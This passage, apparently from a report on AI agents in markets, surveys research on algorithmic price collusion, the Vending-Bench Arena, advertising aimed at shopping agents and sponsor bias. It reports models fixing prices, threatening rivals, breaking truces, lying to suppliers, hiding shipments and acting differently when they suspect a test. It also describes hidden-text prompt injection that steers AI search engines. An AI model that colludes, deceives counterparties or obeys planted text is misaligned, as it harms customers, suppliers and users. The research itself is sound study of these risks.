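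Even a short punishment can deter a price cut. If both firms charge 1.77, each earns about 0.321 per period, and the most profitable one-period cut adds only 0.030. One period at the competitive price then costs the firm 0.098, more than three times the gain. The programs' punishments started out milder and lasted longer, but they usually made the cut unprofitable.

### Collusion or slow learning?

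A program like this updates only the entry for the price it charged. If a low price does badly early on, while the rival is still experimenting, the program lowers its estimate for that price and may never try it again. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022) that programs that learned only from the prices they charged ended up with high prices, while programs that also worked out what other prices would have earned came close to competitive ones. High prices appeared even among programs that gave no weight to the future. The threat of a price war can't deter such programs, so their high prices must be a mistake.

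Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They accepted that programs that explore too little can settle on high prices even in markets where collusion is impossible. But the retaliation in their own experiment is hard to explain as a failure to learn. Their programs also earned much less when they gave little weight to future profit, as the theory of repeated games predicts.

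Customers pay the same high price whether selling agents collude or set it by mistake. Better learning would correct the mistake, but it could make a real cartel more stable, so the two cases need opposite remedies.

Critics also doubted that firms would use such programs, because the programs need long, costly training and competitors can exploit them afterward. A firm would not accept a thousand years of losses while its software experiments, but it could train the software in a simulation first.

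### Traders that hold back

Both explanations can be right in the same market. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave Q-learning programs private information about an asset's value and let them trade on it. Such traders collude by trading less, because large orders move the price and use up their advantage.

Suppose a share trades at $100 but is worth $110. Every 1,000 shares bought raise the price by $1, and every buyer pays the final price.

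| | Each of two informed traders buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 3,333 shares | $106.67 | $11,111 |
| They collude | 2,500 shares | $105.00 | $12,500 |

Whoever sells to the colluding traders loses more in total, and the price reflects less of what the traders know.

The programs in the study kept their profits above the competitive level in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they maintained a cartel through punishment. A sudden price move revealed that somebody had traded too aggressively, and the programs responded by trading aggressively themselves. When random trading hid such signals, punishment was impossible. The programs still avoided aggressive trading, because a few unlucky results had led them all to conclude, wrongly, that it was unprofitable.

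### Gas stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German gas stations, which must report every price change to a public authority. Pricing software became widely available around 2017, but the stations didn't announce when they adopted it. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu inferred the adoption dates from sudden changes in behavior, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

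The 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* reports that adopting pricing software raised the average margin, the gap between retail and wholesale price, by 9% at gasoline stations with local competitors, but had no such effect at stations without any. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, but the rise began only about a year after the second station adopted it.

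This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each owner set better prices, because stations without competitors should then have benefited too. The delay also fits programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other. But the researchers never saw the software, and they could have misjudged when some stations adopted it. Fast programs might also raise prices without learning to collude, because rivals can match every price cut within minutes.

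Evidence on newer software is more limited. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu (Alibaba's marketplace for used goods) have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that firms began using language models to set prices so recently that public data does not yet exist on a useful scale.

### Language models and the wording of a prompt

The practical objections to Q-learning mostly don't apply to language models, which are already trained and can handle markets that nobody prepared them for. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two language-model agents into the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales but not the formula for demand. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-term profit, without mentioning price wars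 or retaliation or revealing that its rival was a program.

The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level under both versions of the prompt, which differed by a few lines. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. The first led to higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

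The agents wrote down their reasoning, so Fish and colleagues could test whether it affected prices. They reset the market to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with notes from another run that recommended avoiding a price war, and let the agent continue. The agent then charged substantially more than it had with its original notes. Swapping in notes about undercutting lowered prices. The reasoning about price wars in the agents' notes is therefore a cause of the high prices.

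People may behave similarly. Fish and colleagues cite a survey in which managers with strong cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills preferred to undercut rivals and overestimated how much they would gain.

The agents also tended to charge less for several periods after a rival's low price, though this response faded over time. This looks like the punishment in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, but *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that such patterns are not enough to establish collusion. Collusion depends on how an agent would react if its rival undercut it, and a correlation between past prices can't show this. An agent may keep its price high because it fears retaliation that wouldn't happen. A bolder competitor could then undercut it safely, so the high prices would last only until such a competitor arrived.

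In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues again found high prices with a newer model, GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. Their results also held when demand was noisy or uneven, when the agents used different algorithms, and when they were told to give less weight to the future.

Real competitors may differ more than agents in a laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* objects that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents, and examines differences in patience, among other things. Patience matters in the example of the two lamp sellers. A seller with a share s of the customers earns 10 × s dollars a day from holding the price and $10 once from undercutting, so it holds the price if s is at least 1 − δ, where δ is its discount factor. If the sellers' discount factors are 0.9 and 0.4, they need shares of at least 10% and 60% respectively, so a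 cartel is possible, but not with an even split. If the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.4, no split can sustain a cartel because the required shares add up to 110%.

An uneven split is hard to arrange through price alone, because customers who see two identical lamps at the same price divide evenly. Sellers with several products can divide the products between them instead. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that chose how much of each product to supply did this without being told to. Suppose two firms compete in two markets, the price in each market is 12 minus the total quantity sold there, and supply costs nothing. Each firm sells 4 units of each product at a price of 4 and earns 32 in total. If each firm instead takes a different market for itself, it sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36.

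In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues found that language-model sellers colluded more when they could write to each other. The study used a market in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade takes place when two offers meet. The choice of model and pressure from authority figures, such as signs of oversight or demands for urgent results, also affected how much the sellers colluded.

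### Cartels among vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents as business managers, made *Vending-Bench 2*, a test in which a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It is told that only its final bank balance counts. Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these machines in one location. The agents can write to one another and trade, but each has its own score.

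Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there in early 2026, as Futurism reported. According to the fan site Claude World, the model recruited all three rivals and agreed with them to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

Later models varied a great deal:

| Arena runs in 2026 | Conduct toward rivals |
|---|---|
| May, Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices and divided markets, but less often than earlier Claude models |
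| June, Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five games |
| June, Claude Opus 4.8 | Accepted invitations to collude |
| June, GPT-5.5 | Never accepted |
| July, Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games |
| September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | No collusion in four games |

Agents enforced some of these cartels with threats. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 agreed to coordinate prices and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When a rival cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that it and a partner had deeper reserves and would outlast the rival in a price war.

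*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". In other Andon Labs business simulations, separate from the Arena, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Part of the difference may be that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. But a given email from Fable 5 was also more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

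A cartel doesn't necessarily make its organizer rich. Fable 5 finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the June games. Arena customers nearly always buy the cheapest option, so a seller outside a cartel can take the cartel's customers by charging slightly less.

Cartel members also break their own agreements. In the July games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts don't show which model is least reliable, because an agent that makes more truces has more of them to break. Customers gain when a cartel breaks up, so a broken truce may be the least harmful kind of dishonesty in the Arena, but it would still worry anyone who wanted to sign an honest contract with the same model.

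The widely quoted balance of $11,182 for Opus 5 doesn't measure the value of its cartels either, because it is the average from runs in which the model had no competitors. The two kinds of balance can differ widely, as the September models show:

| Model | Average balance alone (six runs) | Average balance in the Arena (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
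| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

### Honest with rivals, dishonest with suppliers

Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It also lied to its suppliers. In one run, it paid $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that its current price was $1.00, a price it had asked for but failed to get. The competing supplier matched the false price. In another run, it reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented them as a former distributor's price list.

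Grok 4.7 did much the same on a smaller scale. One wholesaler charged $2.55 for soft drinks, and Grok told another supplier that the price was $2.45. It also wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had invented the number, so ordinary memory errors don't explain these cases.

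Refusing to join cartels evidently doesn't make a model honest in general. The supplier's problem is again hidden information, this time because only the buyer knows what its other suppliers charge. A supplier could protect itself by asking for a copy of the rival quote.

An agent can score well on the test without lying. GPT-6 Astra had the best average balance at the time, $15,515 in runs without competitors, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied.

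### How much weight can the vending machines bear?

Many of these models knew or suspected that nobody would get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 noted in its reasoning that the simulation allowed messages about prices and that its rules didn't list coordination as an offense. An agent that would never overcharge real people might behave this way in a game.

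Awareness of the simulation doesn't always make models behave worse. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it suspected that the simulation included a penalty for collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had refused on ethical grounds, so the same behavior can come from different motives. An agent that fears only detection may collude when it doesn't expect to be caught. Andon Labs speculates that detectability may explain why Fable 5 lied and fixed prices but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to get it to.

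In a more recent case, awareness of being tested seems to have made a model timid. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of how the benchmark sets demand from a paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and came twelfth. Its suspicion was partly justified, because the benchmark includes dishonest suppliers and sudden demands for refunds. The simulation is therefore an unreliable guide to real conduct in either direction, and the problem grows as models' training data includes more about the tests.

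Another objection is that the instructions invite misconduct. The agents' score depends only on money, and according to notes titled *Andon Labs*, on a report about the model Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt for one version of the Arena also included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents. Few employers would write that to a person, but a shop owner could easily tell an agent to make as much money as possible. Fish and colleagues found that a similar instruction, with no threat, led to high prices. The objection therefore casts more doubt on how often agents would collude than on whether they would.

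The number of runs is also small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least as wide as the observed one, 9 of 12 against 4 of 12, would still appear by chance about one time in ten. GPT-5.5 formed no cartels in its five games, but a model that colluded in 45% of games would also avoid collusion in five games about one time in twenty. The difference between Opus 5, which formed cartels in all six of its games, and Opus 5.5, which formed none in four, is much harder to attribute to chance. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a complete split in that direction would occur once in 210 times. However, they had different rivals, and an agent whose rivals refuse to collude has fewer chances to join a cartel.

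### What tips a market toward a price war or a cartel

Sellers can keep prices high without exchanging messages, as the Q-learning programs and Fish and colleagues' agents did. Messages help most when there is more than one way to cooperate. Two sellers may both prefer a high price to a price war but not know which price the other wants, or how to divide the customers if one seller is less patient. An email can settle these questions quickly. Blocking messages would therefore make complicated cartels harder to form, but would do less to prevent collusion between two shops that sell one product each.

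More sellers usually means more competition. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the profit gain fell from 85% to 56% as the number of firms rose from two to four. Each extra seller also makes the repeated-game condition harder to meet. Four sellers can still form a cartel, as Opus 4.6 showed. The five firms in "The Crash" often undercut one another into bankruptcy, although their owners would all have gained from higher prices.

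The five firms also had little reason to be patient. A seller that may run out of cash next week cares less about what a price war would cost it next month, and this can start a price war that ruins it. In theory, a known closing date has a similar effect. Nobody can punish a price cut made on the last day, so every seller should undercut then. That leaves no future collusion to protect on the day before, so sellers should undercut then too, and so on back to the start. Cartels still formed in the Arena, which lasts exactly one year, so its agents, like people in laboratory games of this kind, evidently don't reason all the way back from the end.

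Being able to see a rival's prices can also help keep prices high, as it seemed to in Bichler and colleagues' tests. In Germany, every gas station's prices become public within minutes, so a pricing program can track all its rivals almost immediately.

Even with all of these held fixed, the model and the prompt can change the outcome. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 played in the same games, and one started every cartel while the other refused to join any. More capable models don't necessarily collude, since GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games without colluding. The prompt may be the easiest of these influences to change, but an owner who warns an agent about price wars to protect a shop from ruin may accidentally lead it to overcharge. Such a warning made people charge more in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment, and similar reasoning raised the prices of Fish and colleagues' agents.

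## Does advertising aimed at AI agents work?

A seller can win customers by advertising, without cutting its price or joining a cartel. When an AI agent does the shopping, the ad has to influence a language model, which has never used the product and often can judge it only from the text it is given.

### What an ad for an agent looks like

Almost any text that a seller writes and an agent reads can serve as an ad, including a product's title and description. Badges such as "Overall Pick" and "Sponsored" also influence agents, but the store controls them rather than the seller. A seller can also write a web page mainly so that AI search engines will find it and repeat its claims.

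Agents choose tools, such as weather services or email senders, as well as products. They often find these tools in public directories called registries. Each provider writes its own tool's description and gains traffic whenever an agent picks the tool, so the description is also an ad.

Some tools also return paid ads with their answers. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) looked for these ads on servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents call outside tools. Only 579 of 101,363 open servers, or 0.57%, showed evidence of advertising. The count is a minimum because it leaves out servers that require a login.

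The ads that did appear were hard to recognize. Of 6,499 ads, only 9.3% had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many tools changed their ads to suit the query, but their labeling stayed the same. Users see the ads only through the agent, which may leave out the label even when an ad is properly labeled.

### Position, badges and rewritten listings

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to find out what influences a shopping agent's choices. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The researchers told agents to pick something that would suit a typical person. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews to measure the effect of each. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1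 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

The researchers described each agent's choices with a score U for every product, which adds up the effects of its position, badges and other features. The chance that the agent chooses product j is

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)].

For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen has odds of 1 to 9. The badge raises them to 2.9 to 9, a chance of about 24%.

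The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures in the position row come from applying the same formula to the study's estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
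| Top row instead of bottom | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

All three models chose products in the top row more often, but their column biases differed. GPT-4.1 favored the leftmost column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its bias from the bottom row to the top, so a seller's sales could change suddenly without any change to the store. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also persisted when agents received the products as a plain text list, so it doesn't come from looking at a web page.

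Buying ads can still be worthwhile despite the penalty on sponsored tags, because an ad usually also buys a better position. By the study's estimates, a product with a 10% chance of being chosen would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1 if it gained both a sponsored tag and a place in the top row. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it would reach only about 11%, so the ad would bring little return.

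Allouah and colleagues then gave a seller's agent a picture of the store page, one product's features and every product's market share, and asked it to rewrite that product's description without inventing features. The buyers' agents then shopped 200 more times. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, while one for a phone case raised its share by 23.6 points with Gemini. A real seller could test many versions and keep the best, so results from a single attempt may understate what sellers can achieve. But only one of the eight sellers rewrote its listing in each test, and its advantage would probably shrink if they all did.

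### Praise without information

The rewritten descriptions may have helped partly because they were more informative. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ruled this out by testing praise that contains no checkable claim. An agent saw two tools for the same job and had to call one. Wang added up to four kinds of praise to one tool's description: a superlative such as "world-class", a claim of popularity, approval from unnamed experts, and a promise of good results.

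Using all four together, which Wang calls stacked praise, raised the share of trials in which the model chose the tool by about 43 percentage points, from 53% to 96% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 47% to 90% for GPT-5.4-mini. Wang also ran every trial with the tools in the opposite order, so position can't explain the result. In types of task that Wang had set aside until the analysis was final, stacked praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini.

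Position had an even larger effect when the tools had identical descriptions. A tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher when it came first, so agents chose the first tool about 86% of the time.

Praise also led agents to choose tools that couldn't do the job. When one tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, nano chose it in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with stacked praise. Mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst when it had to convert units. In one task, it needed a tool for a 300 MB file and had to choose between one with a 5 MB limit and one with a 2 GB limit. It picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

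However, praise never led either model to choose a tool that didn't cover the right region or language, such as a US-only weather service for a question about Nairobi. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, so this difference needs confirmation.

Nano and mini are small models, and larger ones may be less easily swayed by sales language. In an earlier, more exploratory test of five models, Wang found that all five chose a sales-heavy description over a neutral one more often than not, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 68% of trials, compared with 95% for DeepSeek-V3. Claude also tended to choose the second tool in the list, so a provider that pays for first place could lose business from some agents.

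### The price of a claim

The share of trials in which an agent picks a product can't exceed 100%, so it can't show how much stronger one very persuasive claim is than another. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solve this by measuring persuasion in money. They add a claim to one of two closely matched products and raise that product's price until the agent chooses it only half the time. The price increase at that point is the claim's price-equivalent. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent picks the product with the claim when it costs g percent more, then

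price-equivalent = the smallest g at which S(g) ≤ 1/2.

Suppose two pairs of headphones cost $130, and the listing for one adds the sentence "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the pair with this claim in all 144 trials. It still chose that pair more than half the time when the price was 12% higher ($145.60), but less than half the time when it was 18% higher ($153.40). The researchers estimate that it would choose the two pairs equally often at a price 12.9% higher, or just under $147, so the claim lets the seller charge about $17 more before GPT-4o starts to favor the other pair.

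| Sentence added to the headphones' description | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent | On a $130 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | $2.08 |
| A neutral factual sentence | About 100% | 2.0% | $2.60 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% | $16.77 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | At least 95% | 21.4% | $27.82 |
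| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (The other pair: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% | $28.99 |

In six of the tests, GPT-4o chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, because any small advantage can break a tie between two equal products. The claim about low stock broke the tie but lost its effect once the price rose by about $2. The sentence about buyers keeping the product broke the tie less often, but its price-equivalent was 14 times as large.

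The percentages are approximate. Estimates for the claim about 10,000 customers ranged from 10% to over 26% depending on the pair of headphones, and rewording the agent's task changed the values of strong claims by up to eight percentage points. GPT-4o is also an old model. On the version of Claude Sonnet that the researchers tested, the same claim was worth only 1.8%.

A price-equivalent also depends on how sensitive an agent is to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing the product with the claim at more than double the price. It also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%, so its choices mostly reflect low sensitivity to price rather than extreme susceptibility to the claim.

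This may help explain why Allouah and colleagues found much larger values. In their store, an "Overall Pick" badge let a seller charge 65% to 138% more without losing market share. Their eight products differed in brand, rating and features, so price mattered much less than it did among Buecheler and colleagues' closely matched products. Products in real stores usually differ too, so a persuasive claim could be worth more there than Buecheler and colleagues found.

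### When claims inform

An agent that responds to a claim isn't necessarily making a mistake. If 10,000 customers really did choose a pair of headphones, that is some evidence of quality, and paying a little more may be sensible. Buecheler and colleagues treat all the advertising claims they study as true and caution that a high price-equivalent doesn't prove an agent irrational. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, also point out that people with limited time can benefit when a system shows them relevant products.

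Some sales tricks don't seem to fool agents. Claims of low stock were worth at most 2% on the models that Buecheler and colleagues compared. For GPT-4o, the words "recommended by audio experts" were worth 19.8% on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, so it did consider whether the experts were relevant. Wadi and Ma (2026) found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that agents look at more listings than human shoppers do, and that a listing's position affected the agents' final choices mainly when they were set to reason less.

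Agents can still be swayed when they reason more. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models and found that reasoning changed which nudges worked but didn't eliminate the effect. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that adding persuasive terms to worse options could mislead even highly capable models.

GPT-4o's reaction to "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is also hard to defend, because both products had the same return rate. And the agents in Wang's tests gave a checkable specification about as much weight as a single superlative, when an agent that weighed evidence well should have given the specification more.

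It remains unclear whether agents are easier to sway than the people they replace, because Allouah, Buecheler and Wang didn't give human shoppers the same choices. For both people and agents, a claim is good evidence only if it is easier for honest sellers to make than for dishonest ones. Any seller can type "chosen by over 10,000 customers", so the claim isn't good evidence unless sellers are penalized for lying. Under a system of warrants, for example, sellers would put down deposits and lose them if their claims proved false.

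### The advertising trap

If advertising to agents works, every seller has a reason to do it, even when all of them would be better off without it. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, demonstrated this on AI search engines then in public use. They created web pages for invented cameras and, on some pages, hid tiny white text instructing the model to recommend only the camera on that page. This is prompt injection, which the next section treats as a kind of fraud, but they also found cases where exaggerated claims were enough.

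The method worked on Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Without hidden text, Copilot recommended the invented cameras 34.0% of the time when they competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. With hidden text, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. In a test with invented news sites, text on one page could also make Bing cite only the site the attacker favored, but this worked at most a quarter of the time.

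The researchers then had four products compete and varied how many of them used manipulation. An honest seller gained by starting to manipulate, however many rivals did the same. But as more sellers used manipulation, the search engines recommended all of them less often than when everyone was honest. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when it read several manipulated pages.

The following table shows the same trap for two sellers, with illustrative numbers for how many of 100 shoppers a day get a recommendation for each seller's product.

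| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | A 50, B 50 | A 10, B 80 |
| **A manipulates** | A 80, B 10 | A 30, B 30 |

A does better by manipulating whether or not B does. A gets 80 instead of 50 if B doesn't manipulate, and 30 instead of 10 if B does. The same is true for B, so both manipulate and end up with 30 instead of 50, and 40 shoppers get no recommendation. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the lamp sellers', except that here customers would also be better off if the sellers could agree to stop.

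Repeated interaction can help sellers stay honest. If both sellers stay honest, each gets 50 recommendations a day. A seller that starts to manipulate gets 80 on the first day and then 30 a day once its rival retaliates. A seller gains nothing by manipulating if the discount factor δ is at least (80 − 50)/(80 − 30) = 0.6.

Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, found that limiting the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate. The example above shows how this can happen. If each attempt works only half the time, a lone manipulator averages 65 recommendations, and two manipulators average 42.5 each. The threshold for δ becomes (65 − 50)/(65 − 42.5), or about 0.67, so honesty is slightly harder to sustain. The defense halves the first day's gain from 30 to 15, but it cuts the daily loss from retaliation by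 more than half, from 20 to 7.5. Hu suggests instead making manipulation increasingly expensive and rewarding sellers with a long record of honesty.

Ordinary praise leads to a milder version of the trap. Wang estimates that stacked praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by about 23 with nano. If only one of two tools uses it, that tool gets 23 of every 24 calls, or 96%. If both do, they return to 50% each. Whether or not its rival uses praise, a provider gains 46 calls per hundred by adding it, so it has reason to do so unless the praise costs more than those calls are worth. A few adjectives cost almost nothing. The providers lose little, but agents then have to choose among descriptions that all contain the same empty claims.

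### Labels, warnings and structured fields

Wang tested several ways to protect agents from sales language. A "Sponsored" label reduced selection of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 points in four of the five exploratory models but hardly affected DeepSeek-V3. Warning agents that some tools were commercial partners changed only Claude's choices, by 12 points.

Providers also have an incentive to leave their ads unlabeled, because disclosing advertising loses them customers and adding unlabeled praise gains them customers. Pouryousef and colleagues found that only 9.3% of real ads were explicitly labeled, so agents that rely on labels would miss most ads.

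Structured fields worked better. A structured field gives one fact in a fixed format, such as "maximum recipients: 500", instead of in a sentence. The table shows how often nano chose the tool that could do the job when the other tool's numerical limit was too low.

| What nano read | Chose the capable tool |
|---|---|
| Prose, no praise | 84% |
| Prose, with praise for the weaker tool | 49% |
| Structured fields plus the praise | 75% |
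| Structured fields only | 88% |

Nano could therefore compare limits in prose fairly well, but it did worse when the prose included praise. Mini did no better when the fields were added and the sales text stayed, but it chose correctly every time once the sales text was removed. Wang recommends that registries show limits as fields, hide sales text from agents until they have chosen, and randomize the order of tools.

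Fields reduce order effects but don't always remove them, so randomizing the order is still necessary. This stops any seller from profiting by always coming first, though it doesn't improve an agent's individual choices. A store that earns money by selling top positions may not want to randomize. Fields also need checking, because a dishonest provider can enter a false number as easily as write a false sentence.

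Pouryousef and colleagues propose a similar format for paid ads. Each ad would have fields for its sponsored status, the advertiser, the reason it was selected and the link's destination. The user's software could display these directly, so the user would see them even if the agent left them out of its answer.

### When advertisers pay the agent's operator

Better listings don't help much if the agent isn't trying to choose well for its user. An agent's operator, the company that runs it, may earn money from advertisers, which creates a conflict between serving them and serving the user.

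AI companies seem cautious about ads so far, judging by public statements that Qiu and Mei collected in May 2026. ChatGPT and Copilot showed ads below their answers, and OpenAI said that ads didn't influence what ChatGPT wrote. Google could place ads within its AI-written search summaries in some countries, while Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a conflict over ads on websites. Publishers want agents to pass them on to users, but agent operators earn nothing from doing so and users would rather not see them.

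Experiments show that models could favor sponsors over users if operators were less careful. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, and mildly instructed them to favor the sponsor. According to a summary by the marketing company Goodie, 18 of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

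These results don't contradict Allouah and colleagues' finding that sponsored tags carried a penalty, since the agent in their store worked for the shopper. Wang cites research by Wadi and Ma in which agents treated sponsored listings differently depending on whom they were instructed to serve.

A biased assistant can also persuade the user directly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or an assistant running on one of five frontier models of the time. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if the participant noticed no bias.

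| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered sales of sponsored books by 5.7 points, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Labels that put off most agents may therefore do little to help a person talking to a persuasive agent.

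It is less clear that the participants were worse off. They could exchange their book for $1, and those whom the assistant had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, most of those who had kept their book still wanted it, though the share keeping it fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive assistant. This is a mild test, however, because the book was free and nobody risked overpaying.

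An assistant can even steer a user without making a biased recommendation. Suppose one pair of headphones is the most comfortable, another has the best sound, and their batteries are equally good. An assistant whose sponsor makes the comfortable pair asks, "Which matters more to you, comfort or battery life?" A user who cares most about sound may truthfully answer "comfort", and the sponsored pair then looks like the right choice.

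Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this with simulated users. The part of the system that made the final choice wasn't told which product was sponsored. With neutral questions, it chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. Telling the assistant that its platform would benefit from a sale didn't change that rate, but telling it to leave out the rival's main strength raised the rate to 70%. The test had only 40 cases and used invented preferences, so it shows that this kind of influence is possible but not that any company uses it. Someone who checked only the final recommendation could easily miss the influence, because the recommendation matched the user's answer.

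Users can protect themselves from some of this influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier sponsorship experiments with twelve models and found that a short request for a comparison table removed the bias toward sponsored products in all of them. Harmful sponsored products were an exception, and the request helps only users who know to make it. Developers could have their agents make this comparison for every purchase, but those paid by advertisers have little reason to do so.

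## How do agents defraud other agents?

Fraud requires deception, so an accurate sponsored listing isn't fraud, and neither is praise such as "world-class", which is too vague to be a lie. A buyer's agent that checks its deliveries will catch some frauds, such as a parcel that never arrives, but it may never find out that it paid for something it didn't need.

### Experts who give the wrong treatment

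A credence good is a service whose buyer can't judge what was needed, even after receiving it. A driver whose car runs again after a $2,000 repair can't tell whether a $200 repair would have fixed it. Buyers of medical, legal and financial services often have the same problem, and AI programs already offer all three.

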